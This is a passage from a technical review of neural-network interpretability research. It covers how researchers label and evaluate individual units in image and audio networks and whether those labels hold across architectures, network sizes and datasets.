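| Accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.9990 | 24% | 70% |
| AUC | 0.9997 | 0.75 | 53% | 100% |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 94% | 100% |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 99% | 100% |

Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names "precision" and "recall", but the table has them the usual way round. AUC is the probability that an input with the concept activates the unit more than an input without it. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit and the label agree. It hardly changes between versions of the label because nearly all the photographs have no dog and don't activate the unit.

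A measure passes if its score falls for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests, and also in a version with idealised units. Only five of the 18 measures pass: correlation, IoU, F1, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds.

The most common kind of test, in which people look at a unit's top-activating images and judge whether a label fits, is among those that fail. It measures only precision, so it can't reveal that a label is too broad. The 75 per cent rule and the rating studies for CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect are tests of this kind. Recall, AUC in the form above and the difference in average activation instead favour labels that are too narrow.

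The way researchers choose inputs can also make a good measure unreliable. Some studies of language models calculate the correlation on a sample of half top-activating and half random inputs. With this sampling, the correlation no longer passed the Extra Labels Test, because the score fell for only 60 per cent of units.

Real mistakes in labels aren't random. If a unit responds to dogs, for example, the label "animal" wrongly adds cats and horses. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories and got almost the same results. They also tried the measures on units with a known concept, such as output units, to see whether correct labels scored higher than wrong ones. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88 on a scale where 1 means that every correct label outranks every wrong one. IoU and F1 averaged 0.81, and precision averaged 0.67.

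They present the two tests as a minimum requirement, and passing them does not make a score easy to interpret. IoU passes, for example, but that does not justify Network Dissection's low cut-off of 0.04. Measures that pass are also affected by how rare a concept is. If the invented monarch unit, with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, is either on or off, its correlation with the label is only 0.16. If half the photographs showed monarchs, the correlation would be 0.85. Correlation is therefore more useful for comparing several labels for one unit than for grading units whose concepts differ greatly in frequency.

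### A crowdsourced test beyond the top images

Calculating a correlation requires knowing which photographs contain the concept. Paying people to check a single label against all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the correlation from a small sample and uses it to compare five methods of describing units.

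A purely random sample would usually be useless. If a concept appears in one photograph in a thousand, a random sample of 180 has an 84 per cent chance of containing no examples at all. The study therefore favours photographs that contribute most to the correlation:

$$q(x_i) \propto |\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$$

Here $q$ is the probability of choosing photograph $x_i$, and a bar marks a value measured in standard deviations from its average. The value of $c_i$ is unknown until people look at the photographs, so SigLIP, a model that matches images with text much as CLIP does, is used to estimate it. One fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly over all the photographs, so that each has some chance of being chosen.

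This sample contains far more photographs with the concept than a random sample would, so the calculation weights each photograph to correct for the difference. A photograph that was 50 times as likely to be chosen as in a random sample counts one fiftieth as much. The resulting estimate is right on average and requires about one thirteenth as many photographs as random sampling for the same accuracy.

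The second problem is that raters make mistakes. In a trial with ImageNet photographs whose categories were known, online workers gave wrong answers about 23 per cent of the time. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found an error rate of 13 per cent in a smaller trial with especially clear concepts such as "lizard". At either rate, if a concept is rare, raters would wrongly mark far more photographs than they correctly marked. If 50 of 50,000 photographs show lizards, raters who are wrong 23 per cent of the time would find about 38 of them and wrongly mark about 11,500 others.

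The study reduces this problem by treating each rating as evidence rather than as the answer. If $R$ stands for the ratings of one photograph, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the concept is present:

$$P(\text{present} \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid \text{present})\,P(\text{present})}{P(R \mid \text{present})\,P(\text{present}) + P(R \mid \text{absent})\,P(\text{absent})}$$

Suppose the concept has a 5 per cent chance of being present before anyone looks. If two of three raters say it is there, a majority vote would count it as present, but the formula gives a probability of only 15 per cent. If all three say it is there, the probability is 66 per cent. The study can also use SigLIP's estimate for each photograph as the starting probability, instead of 5 per cent for all of them.

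Together, the two techniques cut the cost of the whole comparison from about $90,000 to $2,160. Three raters looked at each of 180 photographs per label, for 100 units in a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The table shows the average correlations when SigLIP's estimates are the starting point. In the automatic test, SigLIP replaced the raters altogether.

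| Method | ResNet-50, people | ViT-B/16, people | ResNet-50, automatic | ViT-B/16, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| INVERT | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| MAIA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The method normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three times "dog" plus two times "cat", but this comparison limited it to one concept per unit. Oikarinen and Weng developed it in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* because they found that a unit's highest activations account for very little of its effect on the network. They also found that the inputs that produce lower activations are often very different from those that produce the highest, and can't be reliably predicted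 from them.

*Beyond Top Activations* attributes the method's success to fitting the entire range of activations. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models, did no better than simpler methods, probably because they focus on top images, which makes their descriptions too specific, and because the quality of their descriptions varies more from unit to unit.

The size of Linear Explanations' lead is less certain. SigLIP helped choose the photographs and interpret the ratings, and Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to produce its labels, so it may score higher because it shares SigLIP's mistakes. When the calculation started from the same probability for every photograph, Linear Explanations still had the highest average for both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant. Most methods also produced their labels from the same validation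 photographs that the raters later saw, despite the 2025 framework's advice to use separate data for labeling and testing.

The low scores of all five methods are harder to dismiss. A correlation of 0.2 means that the label accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in a unit's activation. Rare concepts and careless ratings explain some of the low scores, and the limit of one concept per unit explains some of the rest. In the automatic test, letting Linear Explanations combine several concepts raised its score from 0.24 to 0.38 for ResNet-50. A few ViT-B/16 units had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one that seems to be active only on ibex and mountain goats. But for the typical unit in these layers, even the best short label leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

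### Testing a label on generated pictures

A third way to get inputs with a known concept is to generate them, as the *CoSy* benchmark does. Zaigrajew and colleagues later used *CoSy* to test LINE. With generated images, no one has to search thousands of photographs for the concept, and the label can be any phrase that the generator can draw. The control photographs, which show how the unit responds to other things, usually come from the validation set for the network's training data.

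Kopf and colleagues checked the benchmark on output units, where the right label is known. In four networks, the correct labels had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random labels averaged 0.44 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Generated pictures activated the units slightly more than real photographs of the same category did, but the two ranges overlapped heavily.

They then tested labels for 50 units in a late layer of each of six networks. Average AUCs were 0.73 to 0.96 for INVERT, 0.78 to 0.95 for CLIP-Dissect, and 0.44 to 0.65 for MILAN. INVERT chooses its labels by their AUC, so this measure favours it. MILAN often produces vague descriptions, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are hard for an image generator to draw. Part of its low score may therefore be due to the generator's limits, though descriptions this vague are also of little use to a person.

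Every method generally scored lower in the earlier layers of a ResNet-18. This could mean that the labels there are worse, or that simple patterns are hard to put into words and then draw. The benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

*CoSy*'s main weakness, which follows from the Missing Labels Test, is that both of its scores (AUC and the difference in average activation) favour labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all pets, pictures of dalmatians would produce high activations, so "dalmatian" could score as well as "pet". This helps explain why LINE's labels did so well on the benchmark but correlated so weakly with activations on real photographs.

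Replacing AUC with a better measure wouldn't solve this. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the control photographs may contain the concept without being labelled for it, so tests with generated pictures always have missing labels. AUC is a sensible choice here because missing labels barely affect it. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining two tests. Generated pictures can show whether the concept activates the unit (recall), and people can judge whether the unit's most activating photographs contain the concept (precision). F1 combines the two, and a label that is too narrow or too broad would score lower on one of them.

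### Which of these tests exist for sound?

The 19 studies in the 2025 framework all deal with images or language, and *Beyond Top Activations* and *CoSy* test only image networks. Wu and colleagues rated descriptions of hidden audio units, but their ratings measure only precision. Faisal and colleagues, however, reported F1, which passes both tests, for names they found in Qwen2-Audio.

For single hidden units, Das and Hitzler came closest, because they tested each label on new recordings that included clips to which it did not apply. Their first step measures recall. Their second is the Mann–Whitney U test, whose statistic $U$ gives the AUC when divided by the number of pairs of matching and non-matching clips. Both steps therefore favour labels that are too narrow.

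A label can also pass the second step with a significant result and still match its unit weakly. "Loud and smooth" passed, but its unit was active for 50 per cent of matching clips and 30 per cent of other clips. If the unit is treated as either on or off, those rates give an AUC of only 0.60.

The methods for images could work for sound with few changes. ESC-50, the collection that Wu and colleagues used, has a label for every clip, so a program could calculate the correlation between each unit and each of the 50 sounds without any raters. A version of CoSy would need a generator that turns text into sound. The results would still depend on how common each sound is. Each sound makes up 2 per cent of ESC-50, so a unit that is active on 90 per cent of the coughs and 5 per cent of everything else would have a precision of 27 per cent. The same two rates gave a precision of 3 per cent for monarchs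 in ImageNet.

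## Do the matches hold across architectures and training methods?

Labels for units would be of limited use if each applied to only one trained network, so researchers have compared individual units across networks as well as counting the units people can name in each. The counts alone don't show whether the units match. If AlexNet has a unit that responds to dogs, a network with a different design or training task could have just as many nameable units, with or without one that responds to the same dogs in the same photographs.

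### Counting concepts in different networks

Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to compare the last convolutional layers of several image networks. They counted the distinct concepts that had at least one matching unit, so fifteen dog units count as one concept. ResNet-152 had the most concepts, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. In the longer account of the work, Zhou and colleagues place DenseNet-161 between ResNet and VGG.

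The deeper networks lead this ranking, but some of them also have more units. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152, 512 in VGG-16 and 256 in AlexNet, and more units mean more chances to match something. When Zhou and colleagues divided the count by the number of units, VGG came first.

Bau and colleagues also tested the effect of width directly by removing AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripling its last convolutional layer to 768 units. The new network matched many more concepts, although its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, added few new concepts. Width therefore probably explains only part of ResNet's lead.

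They then kept AlexNet's architecture and changed how they trained it to recognise scenes:

| Change in training | Accuracy | Effect on the matches |
|---|---|---|
| Three new random starting points | about 50.0% | similar number each time |
| No dropout | 49.2% | more textures, fewer objects |
| Batch normalisation added | 50.5% | far fewer concepts |

Dropout switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread, which speeds up training. Bau and colleagues suspect that this rescaling also makes it easier for the network to spread a concept over several units. They had found that randomly mixing a layer's units removed 80 per cent of the matched concepts, even though the mixing lost no information. But batch normalisation can't always reduce matches so much, because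 ResNet and DenseNet use it throughout and still top the ranking.

Units in networks trained without human labels matched a different mix of concepts. Bau and colleagues tested AlexNet-like networks that had learned to colour grey photographs, solve jigsaw puzzles or put video frames in order, among other tasks. These networks had many texture units but few object units. The colouring network, which receives images without colour, had almost no colour units. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the task requires. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues later found many object units in a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to write captions, which usually name objects.

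### Object units in a network trained on sound

One of the self-supervised networks in that comparison learned from sound. Owens, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Ambient Sound Provides Supervision for Visual Learning*, trained it on frames from 360,000 Flickr videos. They summarised a few seconds of each soundtrack in 502 numbers, such as the average strength of each frequency band, and sorted these summaries into 30 groups. The network was trained to predict the right group from a single frame, without any object labels.

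Using the method from *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, they counted a unit as an object unit if people saw the same object in at least 36 of its 60 most activating frames. They applied the same test to three other networks:

| Training task | Object units, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Naming scenes, with human labels | 117 |
| Predicting sound | 91 |
| Tracking things through video | 72 |
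| Estimating camera motion | 27 |

The networks' units also responded to different objects. In the sound network, 49 of the 91 object units responded to things with a characteristic sound, such as babies, crowds and waterfalls, compared with only 26 of 117 in the scene network. One of the researchers decided which objects have a characteristic sound, but a few doubtful cases would not remove a difference this large. Many of the tracking network's units responded to grass, ground or water.

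The sound network's lead over the tracking network is less certain. In a longer account, *Learning Sight from Sound* (2017), Owens and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from two standard collections instead of video frames. The sound network then had 67 object units and the tracking network had 61. People appear less often in those collections than in home videos, which probably reduced the sound network's advantage.

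The sound network also complicates the comparison between supervised and self-supervised training, because Owens and colleagues trained it with batch normalisation, which the standard AlexNet does not have. Bau and colleagues found that batch normalisation greatly reduced the number of matches in AlexNet, so it, rather than the lack of labels, may explain some of the gap between this network and the supervised ones.

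### Asking people to predict activations

Network Dissection could undercount a network's interpretable units, because some may respond to things missing from its list of concepts. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* avoids this problem by using a prediction task designed by Borowski and colleagues. People see images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new photographs activates it more, without having to name what the unit responds to.

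The study compared nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others included a standard ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-201 and the vision transformer ViT-B. To test the effect of training data, the researchers added CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B, which were trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million labelled photographs. The ninth network was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a network.

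More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 randomly chosen units, and about 76,000 passed every quality check. When the examples were photographs, people answered correctly about 80 per cent of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant, and people did slightly worse on units from ConvNeXt and ViT than on units from GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine networks. A larger network, more training data, a newer architecture or a different training method did not make the average unit easier to predict.

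Training data seemed to affect where the predictable units were. In both CLIP networks, people did better on later layers than on earlier ones, but this pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Training against adversarial attacks helped people who saw computed images as examples, but photographs were still much more useful.

The figure of 80 per cent applies only to the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs come from the extremes of the unit's range. The researchers also tried less extreme photographs for ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. Accuracy fell sharply, even when one of the two photographs still activated the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of photographs did. In that case, people who were given computed images as examples did little better than guessing. The nine networks are therefore similar in how well people can predict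 their extreme activations, but this does not show that they are equally understandable.

### Replacing the people with a program

Testing more networks this way would have been very expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For a new photograph $q$, the program calculates its average similarity to the strongly activating examples, minus its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. If this difference is $d(q)$, the estimated probability of choosing correctly between the more active photograph $q^+$ and the less active one $q^-$ is

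$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,[d(q^+) - d(q^-)]\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small sample of human results. Suppose the more active photograph has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, so $d(q^+)$ is 0.20. For the less active photograph, the similarities are 0.35 and 0.40, so $d(q^-)$ is −0.05. With $\alpha$ set to 6 for illustration, $p$ is $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 0.82. A unit's score is the average over 20 such pairs.

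The scores correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on individual units. Because each unit had about 30 human answers, even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the program to select units that nobody had tested, the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. In a new experiment, 236 people found the high-scoring units easier than random ones and the low-scoring units harder, as predicted.

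They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower averages, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much of the difference between networks came from their worst units. The best units scored about equally well across networks, but some networks also had a large group of units that scored only slightly above 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

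This comparison is much larger than the one with nine networks, but it isn't controlled. The 835 networks differ in many ways, so the correlation doesn't show that higher accuracy itself makes units harder to predict. Within networks, wider layers tended to have higher scores, although Zimmermann and colleagues note that other properties, such as depth, may explain this.

### How the two measures can disagree

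GoogLeNet has the highest average in the automated comparison, but Bau and colleagues ranked it below ResNet and VGG. Both results can be right because the methods measure different things.

Network Dissection counts concepts in one layer, while the prediction task averages over units from many layers. Suppose one network has 256 units in its last layer, 60 of which each match a different concept, and another has 2,048 units, 200 of which do. The larger network has more than three times as many concepts, but a randomly chosen unit has only a 10 per cent chance of matching one, compared with 23 per cent in the smaller network.

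The two methods can also disagree about a single unit. If all the images that strongly activate a unit share a blurred greenish background, people can easily predict its activations, but Broden may have no label that fits. A unit can also pass Network Dissection's low cut-off for "dog" even though the images that activate it most are so varied that people can't predict which new photograph will activate it.

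The choice of measure matters when comparing stages of training. Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet. The network scored above chance even before training, apparently because its units depended strongly on colour. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Colour units are easy to predict, but Broden has only eleven colours, so even hundreds of them would add little to a count of distinct concepts.

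In the scene-trained AlexNet, by contrast, Bau and colleagues found that units for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. They also found that networks with units for more kinds of object were generally better at a new task, recognising actions in photographs. A network can therefore gain object units while its average unit becomes harder to predict.

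### Finding the same unit in another network

Researchers can't match two networks' units by number, because the order of the units is arbitrary. If two networks have the same architecture but start training from different random weights, unit 12 in one may behave like unit 200 in the other.

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues looked for matching units by correlating activations across networks with different random starting points. Zhou and colleagues summarise the result as many units converging on the same set of representations. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues reported that curve units also appear in networks with different architectures, including AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a ResNet. One of the paper's three speculative claims was that similar features form in different networks. Researchers had identified these curve units by inspection, so the examples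 didn't show how many of a network's other units have counterparts in other networks.

In *Rosetta Neurons*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023) searched for counterparts automatically, without a list of concepts. They compared networks trained in very different ways, including a ResNet-50 trained on labels, two self-supervised DINO networks, a CLIP network, MAE (which learns by filling in hidden parts of images) and three image generators. The comparison between a generator and another network has four steps.

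1. Generate 1,600 images and record the generator's activation maps.
2. Run the images through the other network and record its activation maps.
3. Resize the maps to the same grid, and calculate the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, using all positions in all images.
4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's closest matches.

The following invented correlations between three units in network A and three in network B show how the last step works when only the single closest match counts:

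| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

A1 and B1 are each other's closest match, so the rule keeps the pair. A2 is also closest to B1, with a correlation of 0.74, but B1 is closer to A1, so A2 has no partner. The rule keeps A3 and B3 as a pair, although their correlation is only 0.12, because neither has a better alternative. The rule can miss a good counterpart when a network has several similar units, and it can accept a weak one. *Rosetta Neurons* used each unit's five closest matches, which makes missing a good counterpart less likely but accepts more weak pairs.

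To find units that several networks share, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues kept a generator unit only if it had a partner in each of the other networks. They then grouped the units that behaved alike, which typically left about 50 concepts. For images of tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera, these concepts included the fish, the person's head and hand, outlines, shading and skin tone.

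The method doesn't produce labels, so people still had to interpret the shared units. One unit was active on images of hats, but images generated to activate it showed that it responded to the colour red. A unit's counterpart in another network is evidence that its response isn't an accident of one training run, but doesn't show that its label is right. If red hats are common in the images, units for "red" and "hat" could correlate strongly.

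### How the number of shared units changes with size

About 50 concepts is few for networks with thousands of units. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether larger networks share more. It studied three families of vision transformer: OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio. The networks have about 80 million to 5 billion parameters and about 40,000 to 600,000 feed-forward units.

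They compared each network with an image generator of roughly the same size, using 50,000 generated images, and kept only pairs in which each unit was the other's single closest match. If $x$ is the average number of units in the two networks, the number of shared units $R$ closely followed a power law:

$$R = c\,x^{a}, \qquad a \approx 0.5\text{–}0.7$$

Because $a$ is less than 1, the number of shared units grows more slowly than the network. Suppose a network has 40,000 units, of which 4,000, or 10 per cent, are shared, and $a$ is 0.6. A network with 600,000 units is 15 times as large, so it has $15^{0.6}$, or about 5.1, times as many shared units. That is about 20,300 units, or 3.4 per cent of the total. The proportion would be 2.6 per cent if $a$ were 0.5 and 4.4 per cent if $a$ were 0.7.

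Larger networks offer more candidates, so Dravid and colleagues checked whether the matching rule alone could produce this pattern. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number did not grow steadily with size. Shuffling the positions in one network's activations, so that the program compared responses to different inputs, left only about 20 to 100 matches. Varying how many of the closest matches counted changed the number of pairs but barely affected the exponent. The trend was similar when they required a unit to have counterparts in two families of vision network as well as the generator.

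They also tested the effect of using generated images by comparing an OpenCLIP network with a DINOv2 network on both generated images and real photographs. The generated images gave about 93 per cent as many matches, and the two sets of matches largely overlapped.

The fit is very close, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99, but each vision curve covers only three to five network sizes. In most curves, the type of generator also changes as the networks get larger, so size isn't the only difference between the points. In the best-controlled test, Dravid and colleagues compared two training runs of language models at each of five sizes, with the same training method and amount of text, and found an exponent of about 0.68. The study has no equivalent test for vision networks.

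The DINOv3 vision models, successors to DINOv2, were an exception because their number of shared units did not rise steadily with model size. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint that keeps some statistics of its internal activations close to those from earlier in training. Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how the network arranges features among its units. If so, the power law depends on the training method.

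### Why the shared fraction might shrink

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a simple model of how a network divides its units among features. They assume that there are more features than units, and that the $r$th most important feature has importance $w_r$ proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is greater than 1. The isolation score $s_r$ measures how strongly one unit is dominated by feature $r$ compared with everything else mixed into it. A network with $N$ units divides a limited amount of isolation to obtain

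$$\max \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a muddled feature clearer is worth more than making a clear one even clearer. The best solution is

$$s_r = \left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta} - 1$$

for features ranked above a cut-off $r_0$, and zero for the rest. The cut-off grows in proportion to $N^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta$ = 2, a network with about four times as many units has a cut-off twice as high:

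| Rank of the feature | Isolation when $r_0$ = 100 | Isolation when $r_0$ = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99 | 399 |
| 50 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 3 |
| 200 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a feature needs an isolation of at least 3 for its unit to have a recognisable counterpart in another network. The smaller network then has 50 such features and the larger one has 100. The larger network has four times as many units but only twice as many shared units, so the number of shared units scales as the total number of units to the power of 0.5. Units with muddled features have no counterparts because each network mixes these features differently.

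The model can produce any exponent between 0 and 1 with a suitable $\beta$, so its agreement with the measured exponent isn't strong evidence for it. Its prediction that clear and mixed units move apart as networks grow is more informative. Features that are already clear should become clearer, as they do in the larger network in the table, and the remaining units should become more mixed on average.

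### Do shared units have clearer meanings?

Dravid and colleagues tested this prediction in vision networks using GPT-5.4, a language model that also takes images. For each unit, they gave it the 20 images that activated the unit most, with the active regions marked, and had it classify whether a single visual feature explained them all. They tested five sets of 100 shared units and five sets of 100 other units at each size. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the generators, the proportion of shared units with a single meaning rose with size, while the proportion among the other units fell.

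The judge, GPT-5.4, was tested on ten new images for each of several hundred units, five with high activations and five from the lower half of the range. It classified 79 per cent of them correctly, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. This shows that its descriptions contain useful information, but the test was easy because it left out images with moderate activations. The main judgements are limited in the same way, since they cover only the top 20 of 50,000 images. Fewer units passed when the judge saw more images, although the gap between shared and other units remained.

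A second measure, excess kurtosis, did not require a judge. It is high when a unit's activation is usually close to its average but occasionally far from it, as it would be for a unit that responds to one rare thing. In OpenCLIP, excess kurtosis rose with model size for the shared units and stayed flat or fell slightly for the others.

Some of the difference between the groups may come from how the researchers selected them. A few very high activations can dominate a correlation, so the matching rule may favour units that respond strongly to rare things. This could explain why shared units look more specific at any one size, but less easily why the difference grows.

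If the groups do move apart, people's ability to predict the average unit need not improve in larger networks. An invented example, using the shares calculated earlier, shows how the average can even fall:

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Units with a counterpart | 10% | 3.4% |
| Of these, units with a single meaning | 70% | 90% |
| Of the rest, units with a single meaning | 50% | 45% |
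| All units with a single meaning | 52% | 47% |

This may help reconcile the 2026 results with the nine-network study, which sampled units at random and found no benefit from size. But the largest of those nine networks has 89 million parameters, close to the smallest that Dravid and colleagues studied, so the networks in the two studies barely overlap in size. Repeating the prediction task with shared and other units from the larger networks would test this more directly.

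### Counterparts in sound networks

Neither of the studies that searched for shared units included an audio network. The closest evidence is from Wu and colleagues, who found that units in supervised and self-supervised audio transformers differed in how consistent the sounds that activated them most were. They labelled each network's units separately and did not look for matching units across networks. Two networks can both have a unit labelled "water drops" even if one responds to the drip and the other to the room's echo.

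The matching method should work for sound with few changes. Researchers could play the same recordings to two networks, align the activations in time and keep the units that are each other's closest match. They would need recordings in which sounds occur in varied combinations, so that a unit for coughing in one network doesn't look like the counterpart of a unit for abrupt onsets in the other. Music recordings would also need to cover different keys. Lin and Xia found that a model can represent a major chord with 12 features, one for each starting pitch, so if all the pieces were in the same key, units for different chords could look like counterparts.

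## Do the matches hold when the dataset changes?

The label on a unit depends on both the training data and the probe dataset. Changing the training data changes the network's weights and therefore the unit itself, while changing the probe dataset can change only the label. For example, a unit that responds to flat green surfaces might get the label "lawn" from photographs of gardens and "pool table" from photographs of bars, although its behaviour is the same in both cases.

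### Training on scenes instead of objects

Bau and colleagues used Network Dissection to compare networks of the same design trained on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly centre on one object, and on Places, whose photographs show scenes. The networks trained on Places had units for more distinct concepts. Training on 365 kinds of scene produced units for more concepts than training on 205, even though the 365-scene collection has fewer photographs (1.6 million compared with 2.4 million), so the amount of data alone doesn't explain the ranking. Bau and colleagues suggest that object units are more useful for naming scenes because a scene contains several objects.

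Part of the gap may come from counting distinct concepts, because all dog units count as one concept even though ImageNet has many breeds of dog. A network with more kinds of object unit isn't always more useful. The network that recognised actions best was a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet, which had fewer kinds of object unit than the version trained on Places.

Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and continued training it on Places. They labelled the 256 units in the last convolutional layer before and after, using Broden as the probe dataset both times, so any change in a label came from a change in the unit. Unit 15 began as a unit for white dogs. Its label changed to "white", then "crystalline", and finally "waterfall". Two other dog units became units for horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals. When the researchers retrained a scene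 network on ImageNet, several units became dog units.

About half the units kept their concept, 139 in the first experiment and 135 in the second. Zhou and colleagues sorted the 117 units that changed in the first experiment by what the old and new concepts had in common:

| What the two concepts share | Units |
|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| Nothing clear | 8 |

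Some of these units may therefore have changed less than their labels suggest. A white dog's coat and a waterfall are both pale and streaky, so a unit that responds to pale streaks would need only a small adjustment to switch from matching one better to matching the other better. Network Dissection reports only the best label, so a slight change in two scores can replace "dog" with "waterfall". Correlating each unit's activations on the same photographs before and after retraining would measure the change more directly.

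### Labelling the same units twice

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) kept the network fixed and changed the probe dataset. They applied Network Dissection to a ResNet-18 trained on Places, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden. In the layer just before the output layer, 123 units passed the usual IoU cut-off of 0.04 with both datasets.

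| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 318 | computer | TV | 0.079 | 0.251 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

The first two pairs of labels are close enough to count as the same, but the other three are not. Such disagreements are common. The main text of the paper reports very different labels for 60 of the 123 units (49 per cent), while the appendix, which lists every unit, shows 69 (56 per cent).

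One explanation is that these units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts, and each dataset brings out a different one. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. But if a concept is rare in the probe dataset, a low score is weak evidence that a unit doesn't respond to it. Network Dissection sets the threshold so that every unit is active on 0.5 per cent of positions, whatever the photographs show. For example, a unit might respond strongly to horses and more weakly to flat green surfaces. If horses cover 2 per cent of the positions in one dataset, all the active positions can fall on horses, which gives an IoU of 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. If horses cover only 0.01 per cent in another dataset, at least 98 per cent of the active positions must show something else. The IoU for "horse" is then at most 0.02,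 and the unit is labelled for its weaker response, perhaps as "pool table".

The two collections do differ greatly in this way. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal's images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data. To compare ADE20k and Pascal, they retrained the network's final layer on each one to reproduce the original network's answers. The retrained network matched 75.7 per cent of them on ADE20k and 63.7 per cent on Pascal, so ADE20k seems closer to Places. Their advice is good for describing how a unit behaves in ordinary use, but less helpful for finding out which of two properties the unit responds to, because a similar dataset is likely to contain the same coincidences.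 If the dogs in the training data are usually on lawns, a probe dataset with dogs on sofas is more informative.

Labels can also vary between samples from a single source. To measure this, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* makes 100 versions of a probe dataset by drawing photographs from it at random, with repeats allowed, and labels each unit using each version. In a ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, which included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". The study suggests that Network Dissection benefits from using the location of each concept.

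The same study gives limits on the sampling error of several scores. For the AUC, the measured value differs from the true value for the source by less than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)n}}$$

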